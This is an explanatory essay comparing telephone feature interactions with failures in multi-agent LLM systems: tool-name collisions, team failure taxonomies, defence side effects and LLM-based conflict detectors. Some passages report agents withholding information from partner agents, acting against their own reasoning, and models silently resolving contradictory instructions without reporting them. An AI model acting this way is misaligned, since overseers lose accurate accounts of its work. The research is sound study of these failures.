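Suppose a user wants a correction made on a *branch*, a separate line of changes to the same code. The orchestrator has the browsing agent open the right branch on github.com, then tells the terminal agent to edit the file. Changing the branch in the browser does not change it in the terminal, so the edit goes to the wrong branch. Any one of the three routes might have completed the task alone. With only one route, "the current branch" has a single meaning, much as "called user" did before call forwarding. Microsoft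 Research presents this case as an illustration and reports no measured run of it.

The measurements come from a survey of servers collected from two public catalogues. The researchers removed duplicates and servers that were empty or did not start. They examined the remaining 1,470 with a program that listed each server's tools and used the language model GPT-4.1 to plan test calls.

In one survey of MCP servers, 775 tools shared a name with another tool, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". MCP had no formal way to specify which server a name belonged to, so an agent connected to two of these servers could not tell their search tools apart. One of OpenAI's programming libraries stops with an error when this happens. This meets the standard definition of a feature interaction, since each server works alone but the two do not work together. Anthropic's Claude Code avoids the collision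 by putting a distinguishing prefix before each name, which is much easier than adding a button to every telephone.

Prefixes don't help when tools have overlapping functions. The survey lists 23 similar names for search tools, including "websearch", "web_search", "search_web" and "google_search". This may be harmless if the tools behave alike, but when a task requires a particular one, a model can easily pick another.

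Tools also share the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account, which is measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Half the tools that the researchers called successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned 557,766 on average, more than the 400,000 that GPT-5 could hold. That failure is not an interaction, because the tool exceeds GPT-5's window on its own. Two tools that each return 80,000 tokens would interact in GPT-4o, because its window of 128,000 can hold either result but not both. Similarly, call waiting and three-way calling could not both use a line's only bridge.

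Other faults in the survey belong to single components. MCP has a flag that a server should set when a tool call fails. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 results without the flag as containing an error. A server that doesn't set the flag after a failure misleads any agent that uses it, whether or not other tools are present.

The researchers tested servers one at a time, so the survey shows how common the conditions for interference are but does not show how often they cause agents to fail. Microsoft Research cites another study in which large numbers of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85 per cent.

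### Failures recorded in teams of agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems in which several agents work together, using more than 200 tasks. With the models GPT-4o and Claude 3, six of the systems failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. These rates cannot be used to rank the systems because the tasks differed between them.

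To find out why, experts read more than 150 *traces*, complete records of what the agents wrote and did, from five of the systems. A trace averaged over 15,000 lines. The readers began without a list of failures and named each kind as they met it. Three of them then labelled the same traces independently. Their agreement was only 0.24 at first, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions, tried again on new traces and eventually reached 0.88. The result was a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

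| Category | Share of failures | Most frequent kind |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | An agent repeats a step it has already completed |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent's action does not match its own reasoning |
| Checking the result | 21% | The system stops too early |

Most of the 37 per cent of failures classed as interactions are of kinds that can occur with a single agent. Agents acting against their own reasoning account for 14 percentage points. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for another 12, and a single agent can fail to ask its user. Two kinds need a second agent by definition, withholding information from it and ignoring what it contributed, and together they make up less than 2 per cent of all failures.

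The study does not show how many of the failures were interactions, because it measured the shares of failures only in teams. An agent that repeats a step in a team might also have repeated it alone. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, and compare the teams to badly organised groups of capable people. They improved one system by up to 15.6 per cent by changing its roles and structure, but many failures remained. This is evidence that simple redesigns are insufficient, but it is little evidence about whether better models would be.

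Machine-assigned labels need extra caution. Cemri and colleagues also used OpenAI's existing o1 model to label traces, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal and that different models attribute the failures to different causes. In one case, a system answered that its tools could not find a politician's country. One model labelled this an empty answer and another labelled it a wrong fact.

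*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case that is closer to a feature interaction. Several agents estimated a probability and then criticised each other's estimates. A minority held the correct view, but the criticism eliminated it. Those agents had done their job properly, and a step meant to improve the answer made it worse. In another case, later stages of a pipeline turned weak evidence into a confident probability because none of them checked what the earlier stages had supplied. These are individual cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

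Cemri's systems also have a single orchestrator and a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different owners and keep their information private, much like Alice's office exchange and her mobility service. Some of the failures it describes are not on Cemri's list, such as an agent never discovering what another could do for it. Cemri's list, in turn, includes losing the shared conversation history, which cannot happen where agents have no shared history.

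### One agent compared with several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) ran a controlled comparison of single agents and teams on the same tasks. It tested nine models, three versions each of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The single agent and the team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a lone agent could take more steps than each member of a team.

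They tried four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In *centralized* teams, the agents had an orchestrator. In *decentralized* teams, they debated with each other, and *hybrid* teams had both an orchestrator and debate. One model was no longer available for two of the six sets of tasks, which left 260 combinations of model, team and task set. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change from that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

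| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Commands in a terminal | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average over all teams and tasks was a loss of 0.3 per cent, but some gains and losses were large. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news while another read company filings and a third examined a firm's operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to work through the same sources in turn.

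Crafting is a sequence of short steps, each dependent on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used much of its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

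The crafting results pass the test that Cemri's traces could not. Single agents completed 56.8 per cent of the tasks and centralized teams 28.2 per cent, so the single agent must have succeeded where the team failed in at least 28.6 of every 100 tasks. The number is higher if the team also completed tasks that the single agent failed. In the financial tasks, the team succeeded where the single agent failed in at least 28.2 of every 100, and these are good interactions in Zave's sense.

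Part of the loss comes from giving teams and single agents equal budgets. A hybrid team needed 44 turns on average, while a single agent needed seven, so each team member had little of the budget left for its own reasoning. A company that paid for more computing might see smaller losses.

Kim and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their averages fit the rule only loosely. The best team improved on a single agent at office work, where the single agent's success rate was already well above 45 per cent. Most of the expected benefit was missing for terminal commands, even though the single agent's rate there was below the threshold.

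The statistics behind the rule are also weaker than the paper suggests. There were only six sets of tasks, and only one of the relevant effects passed a stricter analysis, that tasks which are easy for one agent are easier in general. The effect that expresses the threshold, a loss that grows with both the single agent's success and the number of agents, did not pass. A separate check supports the rule, which correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, although each combination used only 20 tasks.

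The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold. This number is an estimate of the extra work caused by poor coordination, based on the tokens in the traces. The proportion of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3 across the teams.

None of these tasks included a human participant. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested agents that serve users in a preregistered study and concluded that the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design.

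### Two copies of a capable model

Kim's agents could often see the same things and duplicated each other's work. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied agents that each hold half the information. They designed 32 kinds of puzzle that a model should be able to solve alone, such as mazes and seating plans. A single model received the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. Two copies of the same model then received half each and exchanged up to 50 messages. The loss, which the paper calls a tax, is

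tax = score alone with the whole puzzle − score of the pair

Scores range from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and each is an average of 50 runs. The two arrangements contain the same information, so the difference between their scores measures how much the pair loses by having to communicate.

All 11 models' scores fell most on spatial puzzles such as mazes, less on questions about relations, and least on constraint puzzles such as seating plans. The weakest models lost about half of their score. Stronger models lost less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher in pairs on the constraint puzzles.

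One of the failures involved two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a seven-by-seven street map. Only the second copy had the locations of the walls. It gave them to the first with the row and column numbers swapped, so a wall at (3,1) was listed at (1,3). The first copy corrected some coordinates but left the list of walls unchanged, and the two agreed on a route based on the wrong wall locations.

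The second copy made the initial mistake, so this is partly a failure of one component. But the program that grades such routes accepts coordinates in either order, so a single model that always put the column first would not have been penalized. The failure came from mixing two conventions, and neither agent in a conversation controls which convention the other uses.

Sun and colleagues instructed the agents to state only facts that one of them could see, ask each other for missing facts, write down the combined information before answering, and recalculate the answer before accepting it. These instructions recovered 38 per cent of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. The models therefore had some of the necessary ability but did not use it unless told to.

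Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether the parts work alone, at least for strong models. Whether weak models work alone is less clear. In its results for pairs of different models, the paper gives GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, an individual score of 0.35. One passage describes such scores as results with the whole puzzle, and another describes them as results for two copies working together. If the first description is right, the model could not do the puzzles even alone.

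The experiment also differs from adding a feature. Call forwarding is useful by itself, but an agent with half a maze cannot find the route without its partner. The puzzles are artificial and involve only two agents at a time.

### Whether stronger models help

Sun and colleagues found that stronger models lose less when they work in pairs, while Kim and colleagues found that teams offer less benefit when a single agent is already good. These findings can both be true, since a better model probably explains itself more clearly to a partner, and it also needs a partner less. When a single agent can do the task, it may therefore be sensible to use it alone, however well a pair would communicate.

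The strongest models in Kim's comparison date from 2025, as do GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the puzzle study. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only model in either study that is clearly from 2026, and its score still fell on the spatial puzzles. These results don't show whether the newest models have removed the effect.

Whether more capable models will reduce these interactions probably depends on the cause. Microsoft Research expects models to get better at handling many tools. A more capable model might also check which branch the terminal is using before it edits a file. But if two tools have the same name and the program that connects them discards one or stops with an error, a more capable model would not help.

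### Defences that worsen another risk

Defences can also interact. Research on this mostly concerns *classifiers*, which assign a label to an input, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed cases in which a defence against one risk made a model more or less vulnerable to another.

Their main example is *adversarial training*. Small changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong label. Developers can protect it by training on inputs that have been changed in the worst possible way. For a classifier f with adjustable parameters θ, training looks for the θ that minimises the average of

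max loss(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

where x is an input, y is its correct label and the loss measures how wrong the answer is. The resulting classifier is harder to mislead. It is also easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular person's record was among the training data, which matters if the data came from patients or the users of a dating service.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that *overfitting* and memorisation explain such side effects. An overfitted classifier does much better on its training data than on new data. For example, it might label 99 per cent of training records and 80 per cent of new records correctly. Someone could then guess that a record was in the training data if its label is correct, and that it was not if the label is wrong. This guess would be right for 99 per cent of training records and 20 per cent of new ones. With equal numbers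 of each, it would be right 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. If a defence lowered only the accuracy on new records, to 60 per cent, the same method would be right 69.5 per cent of the time.

Adversarial training makes the classifier more robust, as specified, but compromises the privacy of the original model, even when no second defence is present. In the same way, the lift's priority for the top floor broke a rule of the basic lift. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for studying these effects, distinguishes such cases from conflicts between two defences, where combining them makes one less effective or the model less accurate. According to *Amulet*, adversarial training can also worsen fairness between groups of people.

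Researchers can use shared causes to look for unreported interactions. If a defence increases memorisation and a risk depends on memorisation, the defence and the risk probably interact. Duddu and colleagues predicted two new interactions in this way and confirmed both by experiment. The 1993 telephone benchmark had used causes only to sort known examples.

Duddu and colleagues write that more training data reduces overfitting, but a model with more parameters generally memorises more, so the explanation doesn't imply that larger models are safer. Results for classifiers also don't carry over directly to language models, which may overfit little and still reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially passages that occurred several times. Amulet states that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind these interactions is still missing, even for the defences it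 covers.

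## Whether the detection methods carry over to AI services

After more than a decade of research on feature interactions, Calder and colleagues asked whether the field had made any significant advance. They thought it too simple to give the pessimistic answer that the problem was still unresolved and "we have failed thus far". Researchers using formal methods had not solved the problem, but they had learned that it is hard because adding a feature takes away behaviour the base system had. Most trials used interactions researchers already knew about, so they couldn't show how many new ones a method would find. Telephone companies kept quiet about their methods, and outsiders could only assume that they used some of the research.

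Formal methods had taken the most effort, with about four papers for every one on run-time methods. That ratio doesn't measure results, so it can't show that formal methods gave the worst return. Calder and colleagues were themselves puzzled about why there were so few papers on run-time methods if those were so promising.

Later assessments are also negative. In the 2004 version of her FAQ, Zave writes that developers of telephone software had never had an effective way to manage feature interactions, and she blames the interactions for runaway complexity, bugs and cost overruns. Khoshmanesh and Lutz (2020), in *Does Link Prediction Help Detect Feature Interactions in Software Product Lines (SPLs)?*, write that developers often find unwanted interactions only in testing or in operation, and that model checking has been difficult at industrial scale. Both assessments come from people recommending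 their own methods, who may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic about the alternatives.

Telephone service stayed dependable without a general solution to feature interaction, even on switches with hundreds of features. Engineers compared features by hand, and manufacturers supplied precedence tables. This worked because a telephone company, at least before deregulation, knew what its features were and added them slowly, and because a missed conflict usually spoiled one call and left the exchange running. How far this experience applies to AI services depends on how many of these conditions they share.

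### General capability from bounded services

The question matters most for a design that Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argues that a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could have the same range of abilities as a single agent that pursues its own goals, which is how many people imagine highly capable AI. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover whatever people wanted done.

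In telephony terms, a collection of AI services is a base system with a very large number of features. A thousand services form 499,500 pairs, and adding another service, perhaps with no engineer involved, creates a thousand more. A developer can test whether one service stays within its bounds, but that test doesn't show what the service will do in combination with the others. The safety of the whole design therefore depends partly on how well people can predict interactions.

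### What each method needs

Each family of methods from telephony and product lines relies on something that engineers could supply there. A system built from language models supplies only part of it:

| Method | What it needs | What a system of language models offers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal search | Written properties and a finite model | A finite model of the program that connects the parts, but not of the language models |
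| Sampling | A fixed list of options and repeatable results | Often a list of options, but results that repeat only as success rates |
| Architecture and precedence | Agreed interfaces | Agreed message formats without agreed meanings |
| Run-time resolution | A way to recognise a conflict and a tolerable fallback | Sometimes a record of every action, and a fallback only for reversible ones |

Formal search carries over only partly, because no document specifies how a language model will respond to every request, as the diagrams that contestants used in 1998 did for features. Model checking can still help with the ordinary program that passes messages between agents and tools. A modeller can replace each language model with a free choice among all possible outputs, much as FeaVer did with conditions whose data it had dropped. If the checker then finds no run in which the system pays a bill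 without a person's approval, that result holds whatever the language models write. But much of what people want from AI services cannot be proved this way. For example, the property "the agent books the flight that the user asked for" fails because the free choice includes outputs that book the wrong flight.

Writing the properties may be less of an obstacle. *TAPFixer* (2024) used 53 properties to check 1,177 home automation rules. A few properties can cover many rules when those rules control the same doors and heaters. Zave found very few such general principles in telephony.

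However, some harmful interactions violate no property that anyone would think to write down. A *skill* is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. *SkillFusion* (2026) reports a success rate on 164 programming tasks of 82.3 per cent with one skill and 71.6 per cent with contradictory instructions. Redundant instructions, which a search for contradictions would miss, reduced the rate to 75.8 per cent.

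**Sampling** doesn't require a tester to know how the parts work. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) generates test requests from a list of characteristics. Testing every combination of them was infeasible, so one of the methods it compares covers combinations of four, in line with NIST's advice for ordinary software. In its tests of a car assistant, which controls features such as the windows and climate, each request involves at most three components. This keeps the requests realistic but excludes conflicts that arise only among four or more components.

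Parts of an agent's instructions can also serve as the options. The *system prompt* is the standing text that tells a model how to behave in a product. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into 56 blocks. According to *Imperative Interference* (2026), a tester can switch 22 of them on or off without breaking the tools or the security policy, which makes about 4.2 million possible prompts. The arrangement described earlier for 20 options works for up to 35, so eight prompts can cover every pair of these blocks.

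The difficulty lies in reading the results. Each faulty combination in JHipster broke every configuration that contained it, so one test was enough. A conflict between skills only lowers a success rate, say from *p* to *q*. For an 80 per cent chance of noticing the drop, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs of each configuration. For the drop from 82.3 to 71.6 per cent, *n* is about 240. Eight prompts would then take some 1,900 runs instead of eight, and the result would show which prompts do worse, not which pair of blocks is responsible.

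These results also become outdated when a vendor replaces the model behind a service, which changes a component without any edit to the system that uses it. Researchers therefore record dates and versions. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of how well models notice conflicting instructions, lists dated versions of commercial models and, for Gemini 1.5, the month of use. A company that depends on such a model would have to repeat its 1,900 runs after each change, which it could do only if it knew about the change.

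Calder and colleagues warned that standard message formats would not prevent feature interactions. Components also have to agree on what the messages mean, which is much harder to define. For instance, MCP's standard tool descriptions don't specify which branch an agent means by "the current branch".

An ordinary program can enforce an order among AI services, as a router does among the boxes in DFC. But often another language model combines the services, and it may not follow an instruction about their order. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tested agents with two skills for the same job. Most of the requirements the agents dropped did not conflict with anything in the other skill, and an instruction about priority did not solve the problem. Precedence in a telephone switch has a much narrower effect. When call waiting outranks forwarding on busy, forwarding still handles the next call.

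Merging the two skills into one file worked, provided the merged file labelled the conflicts correctly and included a correct example that followed both skills. A person or program must therefore find the conflicts first. *One Skill Too Many* (2026), which cites research on feature interactions as a precedent, points out that earlier benchmarks never installed two skills for the same job, so they could not have revealed one taking over from the other. Similarly, teams that tested call waiting on a line with no other features could not have seen it interact with another feature.

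Marples and Magill's run-time manager recognised a conflict when two features responded to the same event. An AI orchestrator calls only the tool it has chosen, so a manager would not see a second response. The manager could still look for actions that undo each other, such as two agents repeatedly reversing each other's edits.

Stopping safely when services conflict is a harder problem. Ending a telephone call does little harm and leaves nothing half done. But if one AI service cancels a traveller's old booking and a second then refuses to pay for the new one, stopping there leaves the traveller without a seat. A system can restore files from a copy, but it can't recall a payment or an e-mail in the same way. It has to ask a person before taking such actions, and people who have to approve everything may well stop reading what they approve.

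### Language models as interaction detectors

Although the comparison so far favours the telephone engineers, language models can now do, at least in part, several things that the engineers had to do by hand. Calder and colleagues wanted research to establish the minimum information that services must exchange to detect a conflict, and agreed interfaces for exchanging it. An AI service can describe in ordinary language what it is about to do, and another model can read the description even if the two suppliers have not agreed on a format.

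Researchers applied machine learning to feature interactions before they applied language models. Khoshmanesh and Lutz use it to predict new interactions from known ones. For example, in the building where flood control conflicts with fire control, a new feature that shuts off the water to protect the pipes from frost is similar to flood control, so it probably conflicts with fire control too.

They tried the idea on the e-mail client, with 21 pairs of features, and the best algorithms were right 75 to 100 per cent of the time. If they tested on the fifth of the pairs not used for training, they had only about four test pairs, and 75 per cent means three correct out of four. The method also measures how similar two features are by the known interactions they share. A new feature has no known interactions, so an analyst would need another measure of similarity for the case in the example.

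The most informative experiment with language models concerns rules for automated homes. One rule switches off a plug at night to save energy, and another turns on a security camera when everyone is out. If the camera is connected to that plug, the first rule disables the second, even though the two rules refer to different devices.

Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026) collected 203 rules for *SHACR* and distributed them among 70 simulated apartments. Of these rules, 88 were in conflict. The table gives each detector's *precision*, the share of the rules it marked that were in conflict, and its *recall*, the share of the 88 conflicting rules that it marked.

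| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional comparison of rules (the better of two) | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rule text only | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rule text only | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a map of dependencies | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| The same, with seven worked examples | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The map of dependencies lists each device, its location, and what it affects. In one apartment, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner sets off the motion sensor in the hall. Under one rule, motion there means that somebody is home, and another rule then unlocks the front door. The link between the vacuum cleaner and the sensor is in the map but not in the rules. Claude found 70 of the 88 rules with the map and 42 without it.

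The model was the same, so the improvement came from the information in the map. Claude did not have the hidden assumption until the map included it, and somebody has to build the map. Even with the map, Claude found only 16 of 31 conflicts that act through the environment, such as a heater that warms a room until a window opens. Marghalani and colleagues trace most of these misses to long chains of effects and incomplete modelling.

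They also warn that the perfect precision in the last row is probably optimistic, because four of the seven examples show harmless pairs of the kinds that had caused false alarms, and the score comes from the same 203 rules. The apartments were also small, averaging three rules each.

More important, 43 per cent of the rules were in conflict. The version without examples wrongly flagged 20 of the 115 harmless rules, or 17 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the rules in a larger system were in conflict and the error rates stayed the same, about four out of five warnings would be false. The warnings would still be useful as a filter before a more careful search, but they would be a poor basis for changing the rules automatically. SHACR requires the resident to approve every repair.

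### Detectors for the instructions of AI systems

Home automation rules are short and fairly uniform. Mason looked for conflicts in the system prompts of three coding agents, which are longer and are interpreted by a language model. The four most serious conflicts in Claude Code's prompt all concerned its to-do list tool. The general instructions required the agent to always use the tool, while the instructions for saving and submitting code prohibited it. Both sets of instructions make sense alone, and Mason infers that different people wrote them, or the same people at different times.

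Checking blocks against one another under five rules, such as "one block requires what another forbids", could have taken 15,680 checks. A filter reduced this to between 100 and 200 by comparing only blocks that shared a relevant topic or type of instruction. Mason labelled 21 conflicts and overlaps by hand and judged that an ordinary program could have detected 20 of them without a language model. The exception involves Claude Code's planning mode, which restricts the file-editing tools. Another instruction forbids editing files through the command line, so the agent may have no permitted way to edit them.

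In a second phase, ten different models read the same prompt and noted whatever they found interesting. Each received the earlier findings and instructions to look elsewhere. The models produced 116 findings for Claude Code and 152 for all three agents, at a total cost of $0.27. Google had independently reported and patched the symptom of one finding, a loss of data in its Gemini agent. But the precision of the method is unknown because nobody recorded a verdict on each finding, as Mason acknowledged in an October 2026 correction. *Imperative Interference* adds that the analysis covers only the text of the prompts, not how the agents behave when they run.

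Precision has been poor on related tasks where researchers have measured it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested language models on finding contradictions within privacy policies. The best combination of model and prompt reached a precision of 26.3 per cent and the worst 9.1 per cent, so a reader would have to check about four reports for each real contradiction with the best combination and about eleven with the worst. The models did find real contradictions that the specialised tools had missed. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 checked written requirements for defects with a median precision of 0.48. Precision ranged from about 0.24 to 0.65 between runs, so a single run could give a misleading impression of the requirements.

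Neither of these tasks is the same as detecting interactions. Checking a false alarm takes little effort when a person only has to read two sentences, but more when they have to reproduce a failure among several agents.

### Drafting properties and simulating users

People forget to write down obvious requirements, as du Bousquet's team did with the end of a call. A language model could draft them.

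*Exploring and Complementing End Users' Requirements in IoT enabled System* (2026) does this for home automation with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Experts write templates listing the kinds of requirement the model should consider, and the method assumes that the devices are well documented. Small differences in wording can also change the output. A template with an entry for the end of a call would probably have helped du Bousquet's team, but only if an expert had thought to include that entry.

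Simulation seems more promising. The random users in Lutess wasted many steps, but a language model can imitate someone who comes home late, forgets a bag and goes out again. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses simulated residents to look for security faults that arise between the rules of an automated home, and reports more vulnerabilities when it includes the residents' behaviour. A simulated resident can also repeat the same evening a hundred times with different rules switched on. This approach finds problems that people would plausibly run into, but it may be worse at finding accidents of timing, such as the one that keeps two copies of Call ASAP from connecting.

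### Whether the orchestrator has both halves

An orchestrating model might have information about the whole task and its purpose, because it receives the user's request and assigns the work. It could then detect that two of its agents are working against each other. No telephone feature had this kind of information about the whole call and the purposes of everyone on it.

Mason doubts that a model carrying out contradictory instructions can be relied on to report them, because it tends to resolve the contradiction itself and continue. If Mason is right, a separate model should check for contradictions.

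The orchestrator also has to receive both sides of the conflict. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) defines a way to measure this. The researchers plant N conflicts in the sources that a team of agents will read, each made of two pieces of evidence that disagree. At each stage *t*, they calculate

pair recall(t) = (conflicts with both pieces present at stage t) / N

The stages are the sources the workers read, the workers' reports, the evidence that reaches the lead agent, and the final report. Suppose one worker reads that a factory employs 400 people and another reads that it employs 600. If the second worker leaves the number out of its report, both figures are present at the first stage but only one at the second, so the lead agent cannot detect the conflict, however capable it is. The measure also records whether both pieces of a conflict came from one worker or from two.

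High pair recall would not be enough either, because the lead agent might have both numbers and include only one in its report. The study therefore counts a conflict as detected only if the final report points it out and compares the figures correctly.

Passing every source to the lead agent in full would avoid the loss in the summaries but use up the context window space that dividing the work was meant to save. When the services belong to different companies, as with Alice's office exchange and her mobility service, there may be no lead agent that either company would trust with information from both services.
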